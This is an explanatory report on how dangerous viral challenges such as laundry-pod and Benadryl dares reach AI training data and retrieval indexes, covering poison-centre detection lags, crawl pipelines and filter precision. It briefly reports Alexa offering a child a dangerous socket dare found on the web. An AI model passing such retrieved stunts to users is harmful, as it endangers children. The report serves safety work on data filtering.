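# Filtering Dangerous Viral Challenges out of AI Training and Retrieval Data

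## What are dangerous viral challenges, and how can they get into an AI system?

A viral challenge is a task that people film themselves doing, post on social media and invite others to copy. Most are harmless, but a few lead people, mostly teenagers, to injure or poison themselves, for instance by swallowing dry cinnamon, overdosing on the allergy medicine Benadryl or biting into Tide Pods (capsules of laundry detergent). Descriptions of these stunts end up on ordinary web pages. Developers train language models on text from the web, and many assistants also look up web pages when a user asks something.

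Young people dared one another to do risky things long before social media. *High-velocity trauma by social media*, a paper on injured children, attributes the recent growth in such dares to the platforms, where a dare is public and anyone can take it up.

### What counts as dangerous

Section 62 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 defines dangerous challenge content as content that promotes a stunt or challenge, encourages people to try it or explains how to do it, if the stunt is "highly likely to result in serious injury" to the participant or anyone else. *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025), published by Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, explains that serious injury means significant, lasting or permanent harm, whether physical or psychiatric. Under the guidance, platforms should consider how likely children are to copy the stunt and how likely they are to be hurt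 doing so, even if an adult could do it safely. Content can meet the definition even if the person posting it intends no harm.

A dangerous challenge is a stunt spread on social media that invites imitation and can cause serious injury or poisoning. This definition is looser than the Act's, whose "highly likely" standard would exclude too much. The cinnamon challenge, for example, usually causes coughing and gagging, and sends people to an emergency room only in extreme cases. The Act also covers harmful substances in a separate subsection, although many challenges consist of swallowing one.

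Dangerous challenges are usually contrasted with the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people tipped icy water over their own heads to raise money for research into ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Khasawneh, Chalil Madathil and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Contributing to Adolescents’ and Young Adults’ Participation in Web-Based Challenges*, use it as their example of a minimal-harm challenge and the cinnamon challenge as their example of a harmful one. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of teenagers' videos on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, sorts challenges differently. It has a category for "aberrant" challenges that are odd but physically safe, such as filtering bubble tea through a sock. It puts fainting challenges in a separate category, life-threatening risk-taking, along with motorcycle stunts, so anyone who searched the dataset for "challenges" would miss them.

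Few teenagers seem to take part in dangerous challenges. CTV News' *Teens participate in online challenges, hoaxes for views and to impress peers* summarises a 2021 survey of 5,400 teenagers in nine countries. In it, 2% said they had taken part in a challenge they considered risky or dangerous, and 0.3%, or about 16 people, in a "really dangerous" one. TikTok paid for the survey and the teenagers were reporting on themselves, so the numbers are rough. Still, in a country with ten million teenagers, 0.3% would be 30,000.

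### Challenges that hardly anyone tried

Some famous challenges had few participants. In September 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against cooking chicken in NyQuil, a cold medicine. The fact-checking site Snopes found no evidence that more than a few people had cooked and eaten the dish, as it reported in *The ‘NyQuil Chicken Challenge’ Prompted an FDA Warning* (2022). The idea goes back to a 2017 tweet, which MPR News described as a joke in *Please don't cook chicken in NyQuil, the FDA asks TikTok users* (2022).

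The FDA's warning may have spread the recipe more than the joke did. TikTok told Fox News that its users searched for NyQuil chicken fewer than five times on the day before the warning and around 7,000 times on the sixth day after it. News coverage of the warning surely drove part of the increase, and TikTok has an interest in how the figures are read, but it is hard to dispute that the increase came after the warning.

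NyQuil chicken was a joke that officials took seriously, but hoaxes are nastier. Zoe Hilton, who wrote the report on the 2021 survey, explains in Hwb's *What are dangerous online hoaxes and challenges* that the challenge in a hoax is fake and meant to frighten people. In the Blue Whale story, a hidden organiser supposedly set teenagers fifty tasks that ended in suicide. News reports around the world linked deaths to it, but according to Internet Matters' *TikTok explores effective responses to dangerous online challenges*, nobody ever confirmed one.

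Whether a trend is real matters less for an AI system than for a journalist. An assistant that recited the NyQuil recipe would be giving dangerous instructions even if no one had ever followed them. If it added that teenagers everywhere were cooking it, that claim would also be false.

### What is left when the video is gone

Challenges mostly begin as video. *A content analysis of the Orbeez Gel Blaster injury challenge on TikTok* (Schneider, Reedy and colleagues, 2025) covers 125 clips related to a challenge to shoot people with water beads from toy guns. The clips averaged 33 seconds. Ordinary users posted 88 of them, and news organisations posted two.

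Very little of such a clip reaches the collections of web pages used to train most language models. A crawl is an automated collection of pages made over a set period, and the best-known source is Common Crawl, a free public archive whose November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages. By Hugging Face's count, about 90% of its April 2026 crawl was HTML, the format of ordinary web pages. A page with a video contributes its title, caption and perhaps comments. The video itself is left out unless a developer separately transcribes it or trains on it directly. A crawl mainly picks up other people's writing about the stunt, which comes in five kinds.

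| Kind of page | What is on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Steps, amounts or tips, in enough detail to copy | A forum post explaining how to do a stunt |
| Participants' posts | Someone's own attempt, with caption and comments | The text around an Orbeez clip |
| Jokes and hoaxes | A stunt invented to amuse or to frighten | The 2017 NyQuil chicken tweet |
| Reporting pages | A harmful act, described in order to report it or warn against it | A news story about the FDA's warning |
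| Clinical or safety advice | Symptoms, treatment, prevention | A poison centre's page on swallowed detergent |

These distinctions are less clear on real pages, especially pages that report on a challenge. Khasawneh, Chalil Madathil and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Self-Harm and Suicide Contagion Effects of the Blue Whale Challenge*, coded 60 YouTube videos about Blue Whale. Fifty aimed to raise awareness or discourage participation, but 45 of the 60 broke a suicide-prevention guideline against overly detailed descriptions of victims or methods. TikTok cautions on its *Online challenges* page that warning videos can unintentionally show viewers how to do something dangerous. Conversely, Ofcom points out that people add "do not try this at home" to a stunt to get it past moderators.

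The mix of content also varies by challenge. Participants and toy gun sellers posted nearly all the Orbeez clips, while most Blue Whale videos were warnings, as one would expect of a challenge with no known participants. Written pages probably lean towards reporting, since journalists and schools publish text while participants post videos, but this is a guess based on how crawls work. Nobody appears to have published a count of challenge pages in any training corpus, the mostly web text on which a language model is first trained.

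### The training route

Most developers say little about how they turn crawled web pages into training data. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for an open model. To illustrate that process, this section follows a hypothetical local newspaper story about NyQuil chicken, published in September 2022.

First, a crawler visits the page and saves its HTML. The Olmo team began with 104 of Common Crawl's archives, ending on 31 December 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. Software then removes the code and page layout and keeps the running text. This step tends to lose the publication date. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web corpora, compares four widely used pipelines (C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC) and marks all four as not extracting this kind of metadata. Unless the date also appears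 in the article's text, the extracted version doesn't show what year the story is from.

The pages then go through filters, which are rules or models that decide whether a page stays. Olmo's filters remove known spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated text, and pages that are not in English. These steps cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. A newspaper story would easily pass them. Some pipelines also filter for safety. *AICC* (2025) describes one that applies lists of blocked addresses and keywords, and whether the story stayed in that collection would depend on the words in the list.

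The Olmo process then removes duplicates. If forty newspapers printed the same agency report, it would keep one copy, and among near-copies it keeps the most recently crawled. This reduced the web collection to 9.7 billion documents. Virality therefore adds less material about a challenge to the corpus when outlets reprint the same text, but forty differently worded stories would all remain.

Then a classifier scores each page for quality, and the team repeats the best-scoring text in the final mix and drops much of the worst. Ettinger and colleagues gave the classifier chatbot conversations and answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, as examples of good text. A clear account of how a stunt works is rather similar to these examples, so it may well score highly. This is an inference from the design, and the team did not measure it.

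In the last step, training, software feeds the text through the model piece by piece and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece. The model retains only what those adjustments preserved of the newspaper story and has no copy to look up. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this took about 47 days, and turning the text predictor into an assistant that reasons through a problem before it answers took another nine.

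The finished model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A single date can mislead because different sources in the data can end at different times. Olmo 3's web pages run to the end of 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia stops in March 2023, so a challenge from the summer of 2023 could appear in the web pages but not in Wikipedia. The model's knowledge does not change after release, however long people use it.

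### The retrieval route

The second route is retrieval, which skips those steps. A search engine's crawler fetches the newspaper story, perhaps within minutes of publication, and adds it to a retrieval index, the searchable store of pages an assistant draws on when it answers. When a user asks a question, the assistant turns it into a search query, and a ranking system orders the matching pages by relevance, and often by freshness and the site's standing. Software then extracts a passage from one or more of the top pages and passes it to the language model with the question, and the model uses that text to write its answer.

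Cutting a page into passages can separate dangerous instructions from the warning that came with them. If the newspaper opened with the FDA's warning and described the recipe in its sixth paragraph, that paragraph would be the best match for someone who asks how people make NyQuil chicken. Retrieved alone, it would give them the recipe without the warning. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa made a broadly similar mistake in 2021, when it offered a child a dare it had found on the web, which involved a penny and an electrical socket.

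The risks from training data and retrieval differ with the age of the challenge. A model trained in 2025 may describe the cinnamon challenge, which was already widespread on YouTube by 2013, to users who were toddlers at the time. A challenge that began last week is absent from the model, and so are warnings about it. An assistant that retrieves web pages can repeat one published this morning, before any moderator or doctor has reviewed it. The model may also lack the background knowledge needed to identify the stunt as dangerous.

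Bad pages are also easier to remove from a search index than from a trained model. An operator can delete a page from an index in moments, and the answer usually carries a link that shows which page to delete. A trained model may have learned about a stunt from hundreds of differently worded pages, and removing them from the corpus has no effect until somebody trains a new model. However, a single page usually has more influence through retrieval, where it can supply the entire answer if it ranks at the top of the search results. In training, it is one page among billions and usually has little effect.

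### Precision and recall

On either route, a filter has to pick out the dangerous pages, and two numbers measure how well it does this. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful pages that the filter flags.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 pages are harmful. A filter flags 150 pages, and 80 of those are harmful. Its precision is 80 out of 150, or 53%, and its recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The filter misses 20 harmful pages and removes 70 harmless ones.

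If harmful pages are ten times rarer, at 10 in 10,000, and the filter errs at the same rates, it catches 8 of the 10, so recall is still 80%. But it also flags about 70 harmless pages, as before, so precision falls to roughly 10%. Pages about dangerous challenges must be a tiny fraction of any general crawl, so even if a filter scores reasonably well on a balanced test set, most of the pages it removes from a web crawl could be harmless.

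Both numbers also depend on who decided what "harmful" means. A crude filter that flags all of the 60 Blue Whale videos has a precision of 75% if a video counts as harmful when it breaks the guideline on detail, but at most 17% if every video that tries to raise awareness counts as harmless.

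## How fast do challenges spread, and when do health authorities notice?

A filter that works from a list of known challenges will miss a new one until someone notices it and adds it to the list. In the United States, the quickest official source is the network of poison centres, which advise people by telephone about possible poisonings. Their staff spotted the laundry-pod challenge within two or three weeks. Warnings about the Benadryl challenge took months, in 2020 and again in 2026. The warning about NyQuil chicken came five years after the original joke, and there may never have been an outbreak.

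### How a call becomes a statistic

The United States has 53 poison centres, which anyone can ring free of charge at any hour. Most of the people who answer are nurses and pharmacists with extra training in toxicology. The centres' association, America's Poison Centers (2026), counted 2,092,689 human exposure cases in 2024. An exposure case is one person's contact with a substance as recorded by a poison centre, whatever the motive or outcome. The count therefore covers both a toddler who licks a detergent capsule and feels fine and a teenager who dies of an overdose.

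In *2022 Annual Report of the National Poison Data System*, Gummin, Mowry and colleagues (2023) traced 67% of that year's cases to a call from the caller's own home, 24% to a hospital or other health care facility and 0.5% to a school. About 68% of the cases aged 13 to 19 ended up in a health care facility, compared with 13% of children aged five and under. A parent who finds a toddler chewing a capsule will usually call at once, but a teenager who has filmed a dangerous stunt has good reasons not to, so the poison centre may hear about it only when a doctor asks for advice.

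During the call, the specialist fills in an electronic record. They pick the substance from a database of about 490,000 products. The database groups these under broader codes, so store-brand allergy pills can be counted together with Benadryl. The specialist also records the patient's age, symptoms, place of treatment and the reason for the exposure, and often calls back later to find out what happened.

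The reason is the most useful field for spotting a challenge. Specialists have four codes for deliberate exposures:

| Code | When specialists use it | Cases in 2022, all ages |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected suicide | They suspect a self-destructive or manipulative motive | 275,504 |
| Intentional misuse | Deliberate wrong use, for a reason other than a mind-altering effect | 53,316 |
| Intentional abuse | Deliberate wrong use, probably to get high | 44,650 |
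| Intentional, unknown | Deliberate, but nobody knows why | 16,416 |

No reason code exists for challenges. Biting a laundry pod for a video would be coded as misuse, and taking Benadryl to hallucinate as abuse. But if a boy took the same pills on a dare from friends, his case could be coded as misuse, or as unknown if he refused to explain himself. Anyone who wants to count challenge cases has to guess from the substance, the age and the reason, or read the specialists' notes. However, Gummin and colleagues report that in children's deaths, the circumstances are often missing from both the reason code and the written account.

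Poison centres' computers upload new data to the national database after a median of 4.97 minutes, according to America's Poison Centers' *National Poison Data System*. Most cases close within a few hours, though one that involves a long hospital stay or a death can stay open for months. America's Poison Centers' *Non-Member Data Request Form* explains that the association treats each year's figures as preliminary until it locks them the following autumn. The association usually publishes the full annual report that December, so a researcher who relied on the annual reports would read about a January outbreak almost two years later.

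The database also has automatic alarms. Software compares incoming cases with a baseline of one to five years and emails staff when something looks unusual. An alarm can watch the total number of calls, a single product, a set of symptoms or some combination of these. The *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers* (Mowry, Spyker and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 230,000 anomalies since September 2006, of which staff had confirmed just over 1,500 as significant for public health. That is about one in 150, a precision of less than 1%. With so few confirmed, it is understandable that toxicologists investigate an alarm before they warn the public.

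### What poison centres miss

The system records a case only if somebody calls. *Hydrocarbon ingestions among individuals younger than 20 years old*, a study based on the same database, describes this as passive surveillance and therefore treats its counts as underestimates.

Deaths are the clearest gap in the database, because people have no reason to call for treatment advice once someone has died. The database recorded 3,255 deaths in 2022, whereas the National Safety Council reports 75,791 fatal poisonings nationwide in 2024, even after a 24% fall that year. Centres do add some deaths they learn of from medical examiners or the news, but a single centre in Phoenix supplied 795 of the 1,183 added in 2022. Deaths that nobody called about therefore seem to be recorded mainly where the local centre searches for them.

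Poison centres also miss most injuries that are not poisonings, such as those from fainting games or toy guns. *A New Spectrum of Self-Injuries* describes a nine-year-old girl who sprayed a whole can of deodorant onto her hand at close range, copying a pain-resistance challenge she had seen on TikTok. She went to an emergency department with a second-degree burn, an injury that gives doctors little reason to call a poison centre.

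Emergency department records can fill some of this gap. *Pediatric injuries and poisonings associated with detergent packets* (Zutrauen, Cheesman and McFaull, 2024) used a Canadian national database of emergency visits that covers injuries as well as poisonings, and searched both its codes and its written descriptions of what happened. A similar search for the word "challenge" could turn up stunts that no poison centre would record, if the patient mentioned the challenge and someone wrote it down.

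In *The Role of Primary Care Physicians in Curtailing Harmful Social Media Trends*, Gupta and Dhingra (2018) complained that no official body monitored social media for dangerous trends and that national youth surveys largely ignored injuries that teenagers caused on purpose. That left the news media as the main source of warnings, and they often exaggerated. Gupta and Dhingra give the example of the "condom challenge", in which people inhaled condoms. News outlets presented it as an epidemic, but most of the videos discouraged it and there were very few confirmed participants.

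News coverage can distort the poison centres' numbers too. In *Laundry Detergent Packets*, America's Poison Centers cautions that publicity about a hazard strongly affects how many people call about it. If cases rise after a week of headlines, more teenagers may be trying the stunt, or more parents may know whom to call.

### Laundry pods

The laundry-pod challenge also started as a joke, with pictures of the colourful capsules arranged on top of food, according to ABC Action News' *The Tide Pod Challenge has prompted 86 calls to poison control centers* (2018). Teenagers then began filming themselves biting into the capsules.

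Poison centres recorded 39 cases of teenagers deliberately exposing themselves to laundry pods in all of 2016 and 53 in 2017, or about one a week. In the first 15 days of 2018 they recorded another 39, or about 18 a week. The Hill's *Poison control group issues 'high alert'* (2018) reports 47 more in the third week, bringing the year's total to 86. The weekly number rose about eighteenfold from the 2017 average, then more than doubled within days.

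HuffPost (2018) reported that the association published its first figures on a Tuesday. This was almost certainly 16 January, because the count covered the first 15 days of that month. The start of the rise is harder to date because the figures for 2017 are annual. The alert came about two weeks after the rise began if it began at New Year, or closer to three if it began in late December.

Staff could detect the outbreak only by counting intentional exposures among teenagers separately, because the total for laundry pods had not risen. TIME (2018) reported about 12,300 exposures in 2017, of which 10,500 were in children under five. That rate would produce about 500 exposures in 15 days, slightly more than the 456 recorded over the same length of time in early 2018.

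Teenagers eat detergent so rarely that even a small cluster stands out against the usual one case a week. This cluster was small, with 86 cases among the about 30 million people aged 13 to 19 in the United States, or roughly one in 350,000.

The association issued a second alert on 22 January. In a press release quoted by Vogt (2018), its chief executive, Stephen Kaminski, said the trend had grown "despite repeated warnings". The 47 new cases came in the week after the first alert, when the story was widely covered in the news. The challenge might have kept growing anyway, or the coverage may have given more teenagers the idea. Some of the increase may also have come from parents and doctors who called because they had now heard of the problem. Weekly totals can't separate these explanations, although the challenge was clearly growing before the association issued any warning.

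### Benadryl in 2020

The Benadryl challenge was a dare for teenagers to take enough of the allergy medicine to hallucinate. Large amounts of its active ingredient, diphenhydramine, can cause seizures, dangerous heart rhythms and death.

Noelia Swymeler, a paediatric resident in Oklahoma, dates the first hospital admission linked to the Benadryl challenge to May 2020, in a conference abstract released by the American Academy of Pediatrics (2025). The FDA (2020) issued its warning about four months later, on 24 September. It had learned of the challenge from news reports of teenagers who had gone to emergency rooms or died, and was only then checking whether there were more cases. It also asked TikTok to take the videos down. Fox News' *Dangerous 'Benadryl challenge' prompts warning from FDA over high doses of medication* (2020) reports that one of the teenagers who died was a 15-year-old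 in Oklahoma.

The FDA might have been able to spot the diphenhydramine challenge sooner in its own database of side effects. Swymeler fitted a forecasting model to reports of harm from the drug among people aged 10 to 25, from January 2013 to April 2020, to project how many there would have been without the challenge. The model predicted between two and seven reports a month. The actual number was higher in July 2020, two months before the FDA's warning, and again in December 2020 and several later months up to June 2024. Reports peaked in 2023, when the challenge resurfaced.

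July 2020 looks like a missed signal, but I would not lean on it heavily.

Before the challenge, the monthly number had already reached 16 at least once, far above anything the model predicted, so a high month could be due to chance. The database also held only 62 such reports for all of 2020, whereas poison centres handled 10,068 teenage cases involving diphenhydramine in 2024. Swymeler cautions that the challenge may not have directly caused the increase.

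### Benadryl in 2026

The Washington Poison Center handled an average of 32 teenage diphenhydramine cases a month in 2025 and 52 a month in the first three months of 2026. On 23 April, it alerted Washington State's emergency departments in *Significant increase in youth diphenhydramine overdoses* (2026).

Staff could probably have seen this earlier. If cases occur independently, a monthly count that averages 32 should usually fall within about six of that average (the square root of 32). A count of 52 would be well outside that range, so if January was already close to the average for the quarter, the rise was visible by early February. But real counts vary more than they would in this simple model, and the centre described the increase as "sustained", which takes more than one month to establish.

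America's Poison Centers issued the national advisory, *Increase in Diphenhydramine Abuse Among Teens Reported to U.S. Poison Centers* (2026), on 12 June, seven weeks after Washington's. Nationally, teenage cases involving diphenhydramine had already risen by 31.9%, from 10,068 in 2024 to 13,284 in 2025, while teenage cases for all substances rose by 5.1%.

| Episode | Earliest sign | Alert | Lag |
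|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry pods | Late December 2017 or early January 2018 | 16 January 2018 | Two to three weeks |
| Benadryl, 2020 | First hospital admission in May | 24 September 2020 | About four months |
| Benadryl, Washington State | January 2026 | 23 April 2026 | Almost four months |
| Benadryl, national | Some time in 2025 | 12 June 2026 | Five to seventeen months |

The data take five minutes to arrive, so most of the lag must be the time people need to recognise a pattern, rule out other explanations and decide to publish. A diphenhydramine challenge is also harder to spot than a laundry pod challenge, because hundreds of teenagers a month take too much of the drug for reasons unrelated to a dare. Updating an AI system's safeguards from such alerts will mean waiting weeks at best. A search engine can index a page about the stunt within minutes, so for most of that time an assistant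 could find the challenge but no official warning about it.

### What had more than doubled?

America's Poison Centers also reported 6,179 teenage cases in the first five months of 2026, "more than double" the number in the same months of 2025. This seems inconsistent with the annual totals, because five months at the average 2025 rate would be about 5,500 cases, and 6,179 is only 12% more.

The numbers count different things. The annual totals include cases in which a teenager took other drugs as well as diphenhydramine, while the 6,179 cases involved diphenhydramine alone. For diphenhydramine-only cases to have more than doubled, there must have been fewer than 3,090 in the first five months of 2025, or about 56% of all diphenhydramine cases if the year's cases were evenly spread. That is plausible, because in the 2022 figures for all ages, about 66% of cases involving antihistamines, the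 group of drugs that includes diphenhydramine, involved nothing else.

The doubling is consistent with the annual totals, but comparing 6,179 with 13,284 would not give a valid growth rate. ABC News' *Amid social media challenge, calls to poison centers for Benadryl among teens* (2026) gives the two figures in consecutive paragraphs, and a hurried reader or a language model summarising the page could make this mistake by missing the word "only".

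### Was it the challenge?

The association wrote that the increase "appears to be driven by" teenagers taking diphenhydramine to get high rather than by accidental medication errors. It cited the share of diphenhydramine-only cases that specialists coded as intentional abuse, which rose from 7.3% in 2020 to 13.2% in 2026.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Abuse accounts for about 816 of the 6,179 cases, and the total rose by at least 3,090. Even if early 2025 had no abuse cases, abuse could explain only about a quarter of the increase. The other added cases must be coded as something else.

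Many of the other 86.8% of cases may be suicide attempts, but the advisory doesn't break them down, so it is impossible to tell. The association compared getting high with accidents and left out self-harm, which Washington Poison Center names as a reason young people overdose on diphenhydramine. In the 2022 national figures for all ages, suspected suicide was six times as common as abuse. Some of the cases could also be teenagers who were trying to get high but were too confused or embarrassed to say so.

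People can take diphenhydramine to get high without taking part in a challenge. Washington Poison Center describes it as a cheap and legal high that social media and the internet have made popular. A teenager can read about that on a forum and try it alone. Challenge cases are an unknown, possibly small, share of the total.

Three children in Connecticut died of apparent diphenhydramine overdoses within about two months, but the link to a viral challenge is just as uncertain there. When journalists asked whether a TikTok challenge was responsible, the Connecticut Office of the Child Advocate replied on 10 June that it "cannot confirm such a connection" (*Diphenhydramine and Safe Storage*, 2026). In the same statement, the office directed parents to mental health services.

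News outlets reported this accurately, but their headlines mentioned the deaths and the challenge together, as in Connecticut Public's *3 CT children die of apparent overdose as 'Benadryl challenge' spreads online* (2026). The second paragraph explains that officials had not confirmed a link. If a search system extracts only the headline and the first sentence, an assistant could easily tell a user that the challenge killed three children in Connecticut, which is possible but which nobody has established.

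### NyQuil chicken

Officials warned about NyQuil chicken even though hardly anyone seems to have made it. After the 2017 tweet, the joke appeared on the message board 4chan and, in 2019, on a Reddit forum for disgusting food. In 2020 somebody made a TikTok video that Snopes considers an obvious joke. The cook calls for "four-thirds" of a bottle, turns the chicken with a hair straightener and pours the leftover medicine back into the bottle. A few news outlets picked the story up in January 2022, and then it faded.

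On 15 September 2022, the FDA published consumer advice describing a "recent" video challenge that encouraged people to cook chicken in NyQuil, "presumably to eat". An FDA spokesperson told Fox News that during routine safety monitoring the agency had noticed social media trends for misusing medicines. TikTok replied that the dish was not trending on its platform. The hashtag #SleepyChicken had 1.2 million views, but most of the videos people could find were reactions to a handful of others. Snopes asked the FDA whether it had any reports of people eating the dish, but had received no answer by the time it published.

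The warning was still reasonable. Boiling a medicine can concentrate it, and the FDA pointed out that the vapour alone could harm the cook. This was useful information for anyone who had seen the joke and was tempted to try it.

Even so, the jump in TikTok searches after the warning is the best available evidence that a warning can spread a trend. Fox News' wording leaves unclear whether the roughly 7,000 searches were made on 21 September alone or over the whole week. Even if they were spread over the week, that is about a thousand a day. TikTok then began sending people who searched for the dish to a page about its rules.

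However, most people who searched for the recipe were probably just curious about a ridiculous news story. There is no evidence that the warning led anyone to eat NyQuil chicken. The laundry-pod figures count actual exposures, which rose after the first alert but were already rising before it. After the FDA's Benadryl warning in September 2020, the next month Swymeler lists as above the forecast was December. She suggests that official advice may have sometimes helped reduce the numbers, though her study could not test this.

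The audience for a warning may matter. The FDA wrote about NyQuil chicken for the general public and described the dish. Washington Poison Center wrote for emergency departments, and its alert mostly explains how to recognise and treat an overdose, without mentioning a challenge. Connecticut's health department also wrote to clinicians, asking them to talk to parents about locking medicines away. Warnings like these two give a teenager much less to copy, but none of the agencies measured whether they prevented more overdoses than a public warning would have.

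## How long does a challenge take to reach a training corpus?

A challenge can reach a released AI model about three months after the first official alert. Washington Poison Center alerted hospitals to the rise in diphenhydramine overdoses on 23 April 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, with training data that runs into May, after the alert. For other models released that year, the training data ended between two months and well over a year before release.

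A public crawler may save a page about the challenge within weeks, and the archive comes out a few days later. Most of the remaining time goes into training and testing the model.

### From the first post to an archived page

The time between the first posts and the first written pages is the hardest to predict. Journalists wrote about laundry pods within weeks of the rise in cases, but the first news coverage of the NyQuil joke came more than four years after the joke first appeared. Nobody seems to have measured this interval across a range of challenges.

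After a page is published, a crawler has to reach it. According to Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl ran from 8 to 21 May and the archive came out on 25 May. The announcements for February, April, June and August show similar schedules, with each crawl taking about two weeks and the archive coming out three to five days after it ended. The April crawl ended on 23 April, so a page published the next day could not be captured until the May crawl, two to four weeks later.

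The crawler may also never reach a given page. The May archive holds 2.16 billion pages from 33.9 million registered domains, an average of 64 per domain. Large sites surely get far more, but a newspaper can have hundreds of thousands of articles online, and the crawler takes only some of them.

Suppose a page has a 10% chance of being in any one crawl. Its chance of being in at least one of *n* crawls is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which gives 10% after one crawl, 72% after twelve and 96% after thirty. This assumes that each crawl is independent of the others, but crawlers are more likely to fetch pages that many other pages link to, so a major news story may be collected at once, while an obscure forum post may be missed for years.

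A crawl is more likely to pick up information that appears on several sites. Athena Forum's *Public health alert*, on a Washington State website about preventing drug misuse, repeats the poison centre's monthly figures and adds that diphenhydramine now accounts for about 10% of the centre's teenage cases, up from 5% in 2024. If ten sites carried a version of the alert, each with the same 10% chance of being picked up by the next crawl, there would be a 65% chance of the crawl picking up at least one.

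### What a public crawl can reach

Common Crawl's crawler doesn't log in to websites or run the scripts on a page. It works well enough for news sites, health agencies, blogs and open forums, but badly for TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, where most challenges start. Posts on those platforms load through scripts, need an account or disappear after a day.

Site owners can also turn crawlers away with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. Common Crawl obeys these files. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) checked the sites behind C4, a widely used corpus built from a 2019 crawl. By 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted at least 5% of the text in C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sites.

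Blocking a crawler stops future visits but does not remove pages from archives that people have already downloaded. A newspaper that blocked crawlers in 2023 may therefore have its stories about the 2020 Benadryl wave in many training corpora, but none of its stories about challenges in 2026. News publishers have more reason to block crawlers than health agencies do, because they can sell their text. Blocks may therefore leave recent crawls with a larger share of official advice and second-hand rewrites of the news. This is a guess, but it could be tested using the robots.txt files that Common Crawl publishes with each crawl.

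Developers can license some of the text that their crawlers are blocked from collecting. Reddit has licensed its posts to Google since February 2024 and to OpenAI since May 2024. Later that year, it blocked most crawlers whose owners had no such agreement. The licences cover a continuous feed, so a post in which a teenager describes taking too much Benadryl could reach a licensed developer within hours but might never appear in Common Crawl. Common Crawl is therefore a poor guide to which forum posts the largest developers hold.

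Videos can enter a training corpus as transcripts. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. Some developers also train on the footage itself. Google's summary of the training data for its Gemma 4 model lists video clips and speech recordings.

A transcript of a typical challenge clip would be short. The Orbeez clips described earlier averaged 33 seconds, or about 80 words at ordinary talking speed, and the person filming may never name the stunt or explain what they are doing. Filters that drop very short documents could remove many such transcripts. A twenty-minute video discussing the challenge would produce a transcript of about 3,000 words, which is much more likely to pass these filters.

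### From an archive to a released model

Turning a crawl into a usable dataset can be quick, because Common Crawl extracts the plain text and releases it with the archive. In May, the text was 5.85 tebibytes compressed, compared with 86.48 for the full pages.

Others take longer to pick up the crawled text. Purdue RCAC, a university computing centre, downloaded the text of the January 2026 crawl on 7 March, five weeks after the end of January. *Open Markdown*, a dataset for training and retrieval, offers 584 million cleaned documents from the March crawl. Large developers also run their own crawlers, so they don't have to wait for someone else's archive.

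The longest documented stage runs from a model's knowledge cutoff to its release. Anthropic's specification pages *Claude Opus 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* list both dates for those models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and the model catalogue LLM Reference dates the announcement to 3 September. OpenAI gave selected organisations access first and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

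The dates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, come from Box, a file-storage company that offers the model to its customers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) covers one of Google's models. The last two rows below come from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a survey on a search-marketing blog. Its cutoff for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, is based on second-hand reports.

| Model | Data runs to | Released | Gap |
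|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Two to three months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Two to three months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Four months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 | Almost five months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, in some areas January 2025 | September 2026 | Five to seven months, in some areas about twenty |
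| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 20 April 2026 | About a year |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | 19 May 2026 | Sixteen months |

GPT-5.6 Sol came out eleven weeks after the Washington alert, but its training data ended nine weeks before the alert. The data could not have covered the resurgence, so the model had no information about it for people who asked that summer without web search.

A new model does not always have newer training data. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, OpenAI released versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 between December 2025 and March 2026, all with a cutoff of 31 August 2025. A challenge that began in September 2025 would have been too late for the training data of any of them. Developers presumably save money by building several releases on one round of pretraining.

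The open Olmo 3 model had a longer gap than most between its data cutoff and its release. Its web data ended on 31 December 2024, and the Allen Institute released it almost eleven months later, in November 2025, although training took only about eight weeks.

### Why a stated cutoff can mislead

A model with a May 2026 cutoff may have been trained on less text about April 2026 than about April 2022, because much of what a new crawl collects is old. In the May crawl, 668 million of the 2.16 billion pages, or 31%, were at addresses that Common Crawl had never visited. In the June crawl, the share was 23%. The rest were repeat visits, and even a page at a new address may be ten years old.

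*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's "effective cutoff" for a source, the date that its knowledge of that source best matches, often differs drastically from its stated cutoff. The method doesn't require access to the training data. It takes versions of the same document from different dates, such as monthly versions of a Wikipedia article, and measures which one the model predicts most accurately. If a model with a stated cutoff in 2023 is best at predicting the 2021 wording, its effective cutoff for Wikipedia is 2021. Old copies of pages in new crawls contributed to the mismatch, as did near-duplicates that developers had failed to remove.

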